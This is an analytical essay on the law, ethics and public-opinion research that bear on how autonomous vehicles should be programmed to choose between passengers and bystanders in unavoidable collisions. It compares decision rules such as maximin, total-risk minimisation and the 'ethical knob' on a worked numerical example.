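Necessity can excuse or permit running a red light on the way to hospital, but legal systems differ on whether it can also cover killing someone. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler discussed a version of the problem in which a driver cannot stop and will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Kohler wrote that a court should "certainly not" punish the driver for turning and killing one person when going straight on would have killed another.

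German law treats whether an act is lawful and whether the person is guilty as separate questions. Killing one person to save others remains unlawful, but a court may excuse someone who faced a terrible choice. English law has been stricter. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, and rejected their defence of necessity. In 2000, however, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins who would otherwise both have died, although the operation would kill the weaker one. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn, has a broader "choice of evils" defence that can justify an act if it avoids a greater harm than it causes.

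These differences matter for software because an excuse depends on the person who acted. A court may excuse a driver who had a fraction of a second to react and feared for her life, but a programmer has months to decide and is in no danger. The Ethics Commission similarly warns that judgments made afterwards about one driver cannot readily become general rules for programming. A manufacturer therefore needs to show that the program itself is lawful. It cannot argue that its car may kill someone because a human driver would have escaped punishment for doing the same.

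Choosing between passengers and bystanders may be easier to justify legally when the choice is made in advance. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that the law already distributes risks of death before anyone knows who will die. It allows vaccination, which very rarely kills, and it rations donor organs. The United States used a lottery to draft soldiers for the Vietnam War. She argues that such rules respect human dignity if they distribute the risks fairly.

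The main obstacle in German law is a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected a law that would have allowed the state to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that this would treat innocent passengers as mere objects used to save others. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that a rule for cars is different because the state would be protecting road users from one another, not attacking anyone. She concludes that a state may require cars to minimise deaths but does not have to.

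When a car can save only one of two people, she proposes that it choose at random, even if one of them is its passenger. An opponent might object that nobody should have to ride in a car that may sacrifice them. She answers that criminal law cannot demand self-sacrifice from a driver, but a passenger in such a car, like a passenger on a train, is not the one choosing.

Her argument supports a public rule better than a private policy. A legislature can weigh the interests of passengers and pedestrians and answer to both, while only the passengers are a manufacturer's paying customers. She wrote before section 1e existed, and parliament did not include random choice in it.

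She would also let legislators consider who is responsible for the danger, so that a car might hit a careless jaywalker rather than another pedestrian. But responsibility is often unclear until later, and some people who cause accidents are children. If a bus driver falls asleep and drifts into the car's path, hitting the bus would also endanger all its passengers.

### The Kantian proposal

Most of these approaches assume that the car has conflicting duties and must break one of them. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* argues that the law should instead revise the duties until they no longer conflict. It starts from Kant's distinction between duties of right, which the state may enforce, and duties of ethics, which it may not. Kant calls an act right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. The paper infers that enforceable duties must be consistent, because it would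 be arbitrary to force someone both to do a thing and not to do it.

The standard logic of obligation already assumes consistency, since it includes this theorem:

$$O p \rightarrow \neg O \neg p$$

Consistent laws never require people both to do an act and to avoid it, but lawmakers sometimes create such conflicts by accident. For example, a town might require drivers to stop at stop signs and forbid them to stop in front of military bases, then put a stop sign in front of a base. The paper treats consistency as something lawmakers and courts ought to achieve, not as a fact about existing law. Until they resolve a conflict, the state may not enforce either duty, and people may choose for themselves. Different jurisdictions may resolve the same conflict differently.

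The paper tests this on a car that cannot stop for five people who are illegally crossing an American interstate. It can hit them, or swerve and kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. In a state with strict liability, the manufacturer pays for every death, so it programs the car to swerve because one death costs less than five. In a state where victims who were at fault recover nothing, it programs the car to drive on and kill the five. The paper accepts both results as legitimate.

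These results look less acceptable in a state that reduces damages according to the victim's fault. Suppose full damages for a death are $D$, the motorcyclist's family recovers all of it, and the family of each of the five people crossing recovers a fraction $f$. Killing the five costs the manufacturer $5fD$ and killing the motorcyclist costs $D$, so swerving is cheaper whenever $f$ is above 0.2. If courts lowered $f$ from 0.25 to 0.15, a manufacturer choosing the cheaper option would have its cars kill the five instead of the motorcyclist, although the duty not to kill had not changed and no lawmaker had considered that choice. The proposal works better when lawmakers address the choice directly, as Germany's did for personal characteristics.

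Consistency also does little to determine what the rules should be. A rule that cars must always hit the older person would be consistent. The paper could reject that rule for denying people equal freedom, but the objection would then rest on equality, not consistency. Where no law settles the conflict, the paper would let a manufacturer choose as it wishes, even if it always saves its own customers.

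When two duties conflict and a superiority relation ranks one above the other, the lower-ranked duty lapses. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) applies the same idea to a car carrying a passenger and a dog, where the duty to protect the passenger cancels the duty to protect the dog.

Cancelling a duty is harder to accept when the conflict is between people. If the law cancels the duty to the pedestrian, killing her does not wrong her. The Ethics Commission held instead that any killing by an autonomous vehicle is wrong. It treated liability separately, comparing the car to an airbag. A death caused by a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to minimise the risk.

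### Which designs remain open

Germany has the most detailed rules, so they are a useful test of possible designs. The table assumes that the car cannot avoid causing harm.

| Design | Position in Germany |
|---|---|
| Always save the passengers | The 2022 ordinance forbids this when it endangers other people's lives |
| Choose by age, sex or health | Section 1e forbids it |
| Endanger a life to save an animal or property | Section 1e forbids it |
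| Mount the pavement to save the passenger | The Ethics Commission's rules oppose it, but the Act has no specific ban |
| Hit the smaller group | The Act does not address it, and the Commission could not agree |
| Choose at random between two lives | No rule mentions it |
| Always spare people outside the car | The ordinance allows it, but the Commission opposed imposing self-sacrifice |
| Brake and stay in lane | No rule forbids it, unless swerving would clearly reduce the harm |

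A manufacturer has to choose one of the designs the law leaves open, or combine several, because the car will do something even if nobody has planned for the situation. Two cars approved under the same German rules could therefore respond differently to the pedestrian in front of the wall, one by braking in its lane and the other by steering into the wall.

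## Decision rules for unavoidable collisions, compared on one example

To choose between hitting the pedestrian and hitting the wall, a car needs a rule that turns each person's risk into a decision. The candidate rules are easiest to compare using numbers, so suppose the car can carry out any of four manoeuvres. The probabilities of death are invented.

| Option | Manoeuvre | Passenger's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Total |
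|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brake in lane | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| B | Steer into the wall | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | Brake and scrape along the wall | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| D | Brake and steer slightly towards the wall | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The total is the expected number of deaths. No option is better than another for both people, so any choice trades one person's risk against the other's. Putting the passenger first leads to A, putting the bystander first leads to B, minimising the highest risk to any one person leads to C, and minimising the total leads to D.

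If a second pedestrian stands beside the first and faces the same individual risks, the totals for A, C and D rise to 0.61, 0.36 and 0.39, while B stays at 0.25. Minimising the total now means choosing B, and the choices under the other three rules stay the same.

### Putting one side first

One argument for passenger priority is that passengers expect their car to act for them. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that a passenger may see the car as a proxy for her own agency and expect it to show her and her family some partiality. Another argument is practical. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) point out in *The Ethical Knob* that if the law made every car impartial, many people might refuse to use one and so lose its safety advantages over human driving.

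The objection is the added risk to the pedestrian. Compared with D, option A lowers the passenger's risk by 2 percentage points and raises the pedestrian's by 12. Under a strict rule, the car would choose A even if it lowered the passenger's risk by only a hundredth of a point. Evans and colleagues answer that partiality toward the passenger can be one consideration among several. Germany's ordinance already forbids the strict rule.

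A car can also choose A without favouring anyone. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. If the passenger counts as one of the others, the car brakes in its lane. This rule differs from passenger priority when a lorry drifts into the car's lane. A car that puts its passenger first may mount the pavement, but a car that follows Lawlor's rule stays off it if anyone is walking there.

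The case for putting bystanders first is that the car creates the danger and its passenger gets the benefit of the trip. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) observe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. But strict bystander priority also ignores the size of the risks. If D put the pedestrian at a risk of only 0.001, the car would still drive into the wall and give its passenger a one-in-four chance of dying. A designer can fix this with a risk threshold like Wongpiromsarn's.

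### Minimising the total

In a hundred such collisions, option D leads to about 21 deaths, and the other options to between 24 and 31. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the passenger or the pedestrian would therefore have the best chance of surviving if every car chose D.

The pedestrian might still object that D leaves her with six times the passenger's risk, and that the rule counts only the sum. The passenger can also object that her risk rises from 0.03 to 0.25 when the second pedestrian appears and the car switches to B, although neither pedestrian is in more danger than the first one was before. Evans and colleagues reject this summing and compare people's claims one at a time. A defender of the sum can reply that the second pedestrian's death would be as bad as the first's, so a rule that ignores her treats her life as worth nothing.

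Harm minimisation can also penalise people for taking precautions. Evans and colleagues discuss a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The car hits the rider with the helmet because he is more likely to survive, which gives other riders a reason not to wear one. A designer could make the car ignore helmets, but then it would sometimes hit the rider who is more likely to die.

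### Protecting the worst-off person

The argument for C comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. He argued that people who did not know what position they would occupy in society would agree to rules that made the worst position as good as possible, which is the maximin principle. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, turns this principle into a procedure for machines. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. In the example, the lowest chances are 0.70, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.82, so it picks C. If manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, and if they tie throughout, it chooses at random. Leben also proves that the procedure always prefers an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

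A Rawlsian algorithm can choose to hit the larger group. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a car with one passenger that must hit either a wall or four pedestrians. Hitting the wall leaves the passenger a 1% chance of survival, and hitting the pedestrians leaves each of them a 5% chance. The algorithm compares these worst outcomes and hits the pedestrians because of the four-percentage-point difference between the estimates. If both figures were zero, the worst outcomes would tie, so the algorithm would compare the next-worst outcomes and hit the wall.

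Leben replies that numbers should count only between people who stand to lose equally, because otherwise many small gains could outweigh one person's suffering. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he also thinks that any rule a machine follows consistently will sometimes offend our intuitions. The reply to the worry that maximin rewards people for being easy to kill is that unavoidable collisions are rare, so people are likely to benefit more from protecting themselves in all other situations than from being easy to kill in these.

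The philosopher Geoff Keeling raises a deeper objection. Rawls was writing about how to distribute basic goods, and survival is plausibly one of them, but it isn't obvious that a *probability* of survival is. People choosing a rule for cars are choosing between gambles. Keeling draws on a standard axiom of decision theory, the Archimedean property, which implies that a small enough chance of something worse can be worth accepting to get something better. Maximin doesn't allow this trade. If C gave each person a risk of 0.179, the car would still choose it over D, even though that would add almost 15 percentage points to the passenger's risk and take only a tenth of a point off the pedestrian's.

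Contissa and colleagues make a similar point. Suppose that going straight has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Under maximin, the car swerves. Yet someone equally likely to be any of the four would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and 22.5% if it didn't. Contissa and colleagues find maximin more plausible when the injuries are certain but differ in severity, such as when either one person would lose the use of both legs or three people would each lose the use of one. That seems right, and it limits maximin's usefulness to a planner, which works mostly with probabilities.

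### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues would let the passenger decide. Their car has a dial, the ethical knob, whose simplest version offers altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. In the continuous version, the passenger gives her own life a weight $p$ between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets $1-p$. Their worked cases endanger only one side per manoeuvre, but the sum extends naturally to options that endanger both:

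$$S = p \times \text{passenger's risk} + (1-p) \times \text{pedestrian's risk}$$

The car picks the lowest score. For the four options, the scores are:

$$S_A = 0.30 - 0.29p, \quad S_B = 0.25p, \quad S_C = 0.12, \quad S_D = 0.18 - 0.15p$$

The car chooses B when $p$ is below 0.45, D when $p$ is between 0.45 and about 0.86, and A when it is higher. Switching from D to A lowers the passenger's risk by 2 percentage points and raises the pedestrian's by 12, so the car switches only if the passenger values her own life more than six times as much as the pedestrian's, which means $p$ must exceed 6/7, or about 0.86. Knob settings of 0.5 and 0.85 therefore produce the same manoeuvre in this example, while turning the knob from 0.85 to 0.87 raises the pedestrian's risk from 0.18 to 0.30.

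No setting of the knob selects C. If the car drew lots, choosing B with probability $\tfrac{3}{8}$ and D with probability $\tfrac{5}{8}$, the passenger's risk would be $\tfrac{3}{8}(0.25) + \tfrac{5}{8}(0.03) = 0.1125$, and the pedestrian's would be $\tfrac{5}{8}(0.18) = 0.1125$. Because the two risks are equal, the lottery would score 0.1125 at every setting. That score is a weighted average of B's and D's scores, so at every setting at least one of them scores 0.1125 or less, which is lower than C's 0.12. On a graph of the two risks, C lies above the straight line from B to D, so no weights satisfy Hajieghrary and colleagues' geometric condition for C.

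The same calculation raises a problem for maximin. Before the draw, the lottery gives both people a lower risk than C does, so protecting the worst-off person seems to be a reason to prefer the lottery, much as von Ungern-Sternberg prefers random choice between two lives. A defender of C could answer that after the draw somebody faces a risk of 0.18 or 0.25, and that this later risk is what matters to that person. A designer who wants C without the rigidity of maximin could add up the squares of the risks, which gives more weight to high individual risks. C then has the lower total, 0.0288 against 0.0333 for D, but D's would be lower if C's risks rose to 0.179.

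The obvious objection to a knob is that owners would set it to favour themselves. Suppose that everyone is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian. If all cars choose D, each person's average risk is 0.105, and if all choose A, it is 0.155. But an owner's own setting affects her only when she is in her car, where A lowers her risk from 0.03 to 0.01. Each owner therefore does better by choosing A whatever the others do, but when all of them choose it, they are worse off than if all had chosen D. This prisoner's dilemma supports Gogoll and Müller's conclusion, as summarised by Contissa and colleagues, that a mandatory setting is in everyone's interest. People who walk everywhere have a stronger complaint, because under A they face the pedestrian's risk of 0.30 and never benefit from the passenger's lower risk.

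Contissa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a passenger who values her life 99 times as much as anyone else's. Her car can either kill another person for certain or take a 2% risk of killing her. It kills the other person, since 0.99 × 0.02 is more than 0.01 × 1. They propose higher insurance premiums for selfish settings and a legal limit on selfishness, with manufacturers liable if a knob allows illegal choices. The limit is the more important remedy, because premiums alone would let richer owners buy more protection at other people's expense. In the four-option case, a limit of 0.85 would be enough to prevent the car from choosing A.

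They also see a legal advantage in the knob, because a passenger whose own life is at stake may be able to plead necessity where a programmer could not. This is doubtful because, as they note, the defence usually requires a present danger, and nobody is in danger when the passenger sets the knob.

### Ethical valence theory

A designer might instead have the car protect one side only up to a limit, as in the ethical valence theory of Evans and colleagues. In this theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that kind of person. A "moral profile" combines claims and valences. Under *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the person with the highest valence as long as the risk to its own passenger is not severe. Under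 *threshold egoism*, it protects its passenger as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe.

If the pedestrian has the higher valence, the choice among the four options depends on what counts as severe:

| Severe means a risk above | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | D | B |
| 0.15 | C | C |
| 0.20 | C | D |
| 0.30 | B | A |

With the strictest threshold, the "egoist" car chooses B and drives its own passenger into the wall, because only B keeps the pedestrian's risk below the limit. The "altruist" car rejects B and C as too dangerous for its passenger and chooses D.

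Evans and colleagues get the same inversion in their simulation, where a car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a pedestrian or a wall. At 54 km/h all three collisions are severe, so the altruist car defaults to protecting its passengers and hits the pedestrian, while the egoist car hits the wall. At 27 km/h hitting the pedestrian or the wall is no longer severe, and the altruist car hits the wall while the egoist car hits the pedestrian. A passenger who selected "altruism" would probably not expect the car to hit the pedestrian at the higher speed.

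The theory is attractive because it can follow public attitudes without copying all of them, since the designers decide which features may affect a valence. The simulation gives the highest rank to a young pedestrian, which German law would forbid. Evans and colleagues accept that such legal rules leave designers little to use beyond categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and suggest ranking people by vulnerability instead. This ranking answers the charge of discrimination fairly well, but it does not remove the sudden reversals, which come from the hard threshold.

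### Planners that distribute risk

All these rules also apply to the small risks of ordinary driving, where researchers can test them in simulation. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The harm estimate, from 0 to 1, comes from statistical models fitted to American crash records, with separate models for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. It takes into account the masses, speeds, angle and area of impact, but not age, sex or property damage.

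The planner then adds up four terms:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk over all road users, so it favours a low total.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it favours equality.
- $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. An exponent can reduce its influence.
- $J_R$ is a discount for responsibility. The planner gives less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules, who bring a heavy, fast vehicle onto the road, or who had more room to avoid the danger.

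In the four-option case, every option could kill somebody, so $J_M$ is the same for all of them. If we leave out responsibility and weight $J_B$ and the equality term $J_E$ equally, the costs are 0.445 for A, 0.375 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.255 for D, so the planner picks C. The knob could not pick C, because it uses a weighted sum of the two risks, while $J_E$ uses the difference between them. The planner still picks C when $J_E$ has only slightly more than a tenth of the weight of $J_B$.

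With equal weights, the equality term would make the planner expose each person to a risk of 0.20 rather than choose D, which is safer for both. Reducing the weight on equality to half that of $J_B$ would prevent this particular mistake. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example and want society to agree on the real ones.

Responsibility can also change the choice. A car that minimised total risk would switch from D to B if it discounted the passenger's risk by a fifth because she brought a heavy vehicle. It would switch to A only if it discounted a careless pedestrian's risk by more than five sixths.

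Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both made everyone safer than the standard planner did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and reduced their risk by more than it increased the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore higher risks than the car's occupants, since a collision hurts them more.

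The crashes that happened in the simulation support this less clearly. The harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test.

Two later studies test whether protecting others has to cost the passenger anything. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the first three cost terms to train a driving agent by trial and error. It practised on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, with a limit on the total cost it could incur, and learned more often from the rare moments of high risk. Li and Okhrin then tested it on 75 new scenes. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

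| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (no risk cost) | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish (own risk only) | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical (everyone's risk) | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical agent was safer for its own passenger than the selfish one. Li and Okhrin attribute this to its smoother, more cautious driving, which protects both sides in an interaction. In one scene, the car follows a cyclist while a queue fills the opposite lane. The standard agent tries to squeeze past, while the ethical agent stays behind the cyclist.

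The advantage is not entirely reliable. With the loosest limit, the selfish agent had a lower risk to itself than the ethical agent, 0.025 against 0.031. The results also varied so much between scenes that the spread in the ethical agent's risk to others was as large as its average. In a simpler version of the agent, training on everyone's risk left other people in more danger than selfish training did, 0.213 against 0.158. The program also scored risks to pedestrians and cyclists using their recorded movements with some noise added, information that a car on the road could not have.

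In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) calculate risk twice, once from the car's position and once from the other road user's, allowing for how well that person can predict the car. The earlier planners treat risk as the same from both positions, but it can differ. When a car overtakes in another driver's blind spot, its planner may calculate that it has left enough room, but the other driver doesn't know this. An egoistic planner minimises the risk from the car's position, an altruistic planner minimises the risk from the other road user's, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two.

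The three planners ran in 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a motorway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put its own car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. This is evidence against giving bystanders strict priority in everyday driving.

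The other road users' uncertainty about what the car would do changed its manoeuvre as well as the score. At one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict the car well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they couldn't. Tolksdorf and colleagues set these levels of uncertainty by hand because models of how other people predict a car are still at an early stage. As in the 2022 study, the other road users did not react to the car.

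These studies are good evidence that a planner that accounts for other people's risk can make them safer with little or no disadvantage to its passenger. They are much weaker evidence about options like A to D, because most of the improvement comes from avoiding danger earlier. Once the car has no safe path left, making one person safer usually puts another at greater risk.

### When an estimate or a delay reverses the choice

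The rules assume that the car knows the risks, but small errors in its estimates can change the decision. D's total is only 0.03 below C's, so if the pedestrian's true risk under D is 0.22 instead of 0.18, minimising the total should have led to C. If the passenger's true risk in hitting the wall is 0.20 instead of 0.25, it should have led to B.

Errors of this size are likely. For vehicle occupants, Evans and colleagues use crash data on people aged 16 to 55 who were wearing seat belts in the front seats of cars that did not roll over. A child in the back seat may fare quite differently. The car usually has no information about how its passengers are sitting or how strong the other vehicle's structure is. A planner that always chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated danger will also tend to favour manoeuvres whose danger it has underestimated.

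Doubts about perception matter even more. If the car is only 50% sure that the shape ahead is a pedestrian rather than, say, a windblown sheet of plastic, all the pedestrian's risks halve. Maximin then ranks D above C, because D's highest risk falls to 0.09, while the passenger's risk under C is still 0.12. If the car is less than one-sixth sure, minimising total risk means braking in its lane. Strict bystander priority still sends the car into the wall, however unlikely it is that the shape is a pedestrian.

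Waiting for better information can also remove options. Evans and colleagues plan in steps of half a second, in which a car at 54 km/h travels 7.5 metres. If the car has to start turning within that distance to reach the wall, a half-second delay removes B and perhaps C. If only A and D remain, the rules that would have chosen B or C now choose D. Goodall, a transport researcher, points out that there is also rarely time to ask a human. Braking while the car computes is therefore a sensible default. It lowers the speed of any impact, and braking for a false alarm does the passenger little harm.

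### A fallback within the defeasible rules

A collision rule should not compete with the ordinary traffic rules on every trip. It belongs in the rule set as a fallback that applies only when no acceptable option remains:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1:&\quad \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{EndangerPassenger}\\
r_2:&\quad \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{EndangerBystander}\\
r_3:&\quad \textit{NoSafeOption} \Rightarrow_O \textit{Fallback}
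\end{aligned}$$

Here *Fallback* means the manoeuvre that the chosen decision rule selects. The condition of $r_3$ needs a careful definition because almost every path carries some risk. Leben defines a dilemma as a situation in which every action takes the car's predicted path into another object's "danger cone", the region where a collision becomes likely. In ethical valence theory, deliberation starts when every action would break at least one of three duties: to protect passengers, to protect other road users, and to obey traffic law.

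Geisslinger and colleagues build the fallback into their planner by sorting paths into four levels of validity. The planner can use a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if no path at a higher level exists. It balances risk against comfort and progress while valid paths remain, and compares paths by risk alone when there are none. It replans at every time step, so it returns to normal driving as soon as a valid path appears.

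The fallback may require a manoeuvre that an ordinary rule forbids, such as crossing a solid line. Evans and colleagues prioritise avoiding harm to people over following the traffic code. An encoder can express this priority by ranking $r_3$ above the line rule. As with the officer's order to stop at a junction, the encoder must also state that the manoeuvre implies crossing the line.

$r_1$ and $r_2$ should be treated differently. If the selected manoeuvre is D, and the program infers that a duty to choose D is also a duty to endanger the pedestrian, then ranking $r_3$ above $r_2$ cancels the duty owed to her, and the log shows no breach. Without that inference, both duties stay in force, just as the company in the shipping case was still bound by the contract it could not perform. The car carries out D and records that it endangered a bystander because it had no safe option. An investigator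 can then check whether a safe option existed.

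## What opinion studies show and how much collision dilemmas matter

The law leaves open several decision rules for unavoidable collisions, all of which face serious objections, so some researchers have asked the public how cars should choose. In most of these studies, researchers describe a crash in which somebody is certain to die and ask who it should be. Critics doubt that the answers matter much, because cars may rarely face such a choice.

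### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved. Most participants therefore wanted the car to save the larger group rather than to put bystanders first.

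People were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated on a scale up to 100 how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the sixth survey, with 393 participants, the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. A 2025 review, *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles*, describes a similar mismatch in a survey whose respondents would even pay extra for a car that prioritised its passengers.

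Like Contissa and colleagues, Bonnefon and colleagues worried that a law requiring automated cars to minimise deaths might lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose, using invented figures, that automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the law would prevent five more. If the law delayed adoption by even two days, the delay would lead to about as many deaths as the law prevents in a year.

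The surveys are weak evidence that any such delay would happen. The participants had just imagined a crash that killed them or their family, which few people do when they choose a car, and robotaxi passengers don't buy a car. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warned that the gap reflected early opinion on a new issue and might not last.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game launched in 2016 to collect about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In one scenario, a car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside it. Players saw 13 scenarios per session, which varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social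 status, and whether they were in the car. The team then estimated how much each factor affected players' choices.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was so weak that Awad and colleagues doubted its relevance to policy.

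"The Moral Machine Experiment" compared responses from 130 countries, which fell into three broad clusters. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere. In the Southern cluster, which covers Latin America and some countries with French influence, it was stronger, as was the preference for sparing women. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was about equally weak in all three clusters.

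Players chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. The huge sample makes random error tiny, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if people who enjoy such games differ from everyone else. Awad and colleagues reply that the results match known cultural differences, which is some reassurance, and that their players probably resemble the people who will use driverless cars first. In a laboratory study, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, 34 participants also tended to spare the larger group and to spare pedestrians rather than passengers.

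The game also made every outcome certain, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. When deaths are certain, minimising total deaths and Leben's version of maximin both lead the car to kill one person instead of five, so a designer can't use the strong preference for saving more lives as evidence for one rule over the other.

### Letting people refuse to choose

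The Moral Machine gave players no way to say that a difference between victims should be ignored. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simplified versions of its questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group to save, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose would save the women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment, when offered, was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, including the one about passengers and pedestrians. The exception was the question of whether to save more people or fewer.

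In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues objected that the third option sounded nicer because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had tried a blunter wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 percentage points or more on half the questions. Awad and colleagues also reported on 585,531 players who had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count. These players still strongly favoured the young, but on passengers and pedestrians their most common position was the midpoint, which gives neither side priority. The two teams' data agree on this point, though the teams disagree about age.

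A car can't act on "treat them equally" without a more specific rule, so Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, offered 102 people rules that ignore personal characteristics. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to pick at random and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each question offered only one of these rules, so participants didn't compare them directly. In the questions about a child and an elderly person, they chose the impartial option only 41% of the time.

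Staying on course is impartial between a man and a woman who might equally well be in the car's path, but not between a passenger and a pedestrian. In the wall case, the person ahead is always outside the car, so staying in the lane always puts her at greater risk than the passenger. Paulo and colleagues did not ask about passengers, so their results don't show that people would accept staying on course in this case.

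The format of a question can affect the answers as much as the options do. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 professional ethicists to rate human drivers in ordinary traffic, such as a parent who either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. About half read descriptions and the others watched videos. On a ten-point scale, readers gave drivers who broke the rule 5.17 and those who obeyed it 3.79. Viewers preferred the drivers who obeyed, giving them 4.94 and the rule-breakers 3.28. The team could not tell which of several explanations for the difference was right. A manufacturer that wanted to know when the public would accept a car breaking a rule could get opposite answers from the two formats.

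### What opinions can justify

Surveys are most useful for predicting how people will react to crashes. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash if a car that gives children no special status kills a child. German law forbids choosing by age, so a manufacturer there can't avoid the backlash by changing the program, but it can prepare an explanation. Predictions should be cautious, because attitudes may change once there are real victims.

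*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of simulator studies, quotes the view that machines' ethical decisions should be based on those humans make in the same context. But people's choices can reflect prejudice. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces players to choose between black and white victims. The results might reveal a racial bias, and nobody would conclude that cars should copy it. Using a majority preference to justify how cars should behave requires a separate argument that the preference is fair. Awad and colleagues agree that public preferences should not be the primary arbiter of policy.

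A majority's preference can also be unfair to the people who bear the risk. If most respondents drive and few cycle, the majority could favour a rule that is convenient for drivers but dangerous for cyclists. A legislature can consider survey data in its debate without using it as a substitute for that debate.

### How often a real choice arises

No one seems to have counted from crash data how often a driver or vehicle has had to choose between victims. Awad and colleagues call the frequency "extremely hard to estimate". Drivers who die can't report that they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have realised that they did. A record of what the vehicle hit is not enough to identify a dilemma, because a choice existed only if another manoeuvre was possible and would have endangered someone else.

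*All things equal*, a 2025 study of experts on autonomous vehicles, reports that some researchers think technology can prevent collision dilemmas or that they will be too rare to matter. Others answer that, with billions of miles driven every year, even rare events are bound to occur. Both could be right, because if a dilemma arose once in a billion miles, a fleet driving 100 billion miles a year would meet 100 of them, yet almost no passenger would ever see one. If driverless cars log every use of a fallback rule for collisions, investigators could eventually work out the actual rate by counting the cases in which the available manoeuvres endangered different people.

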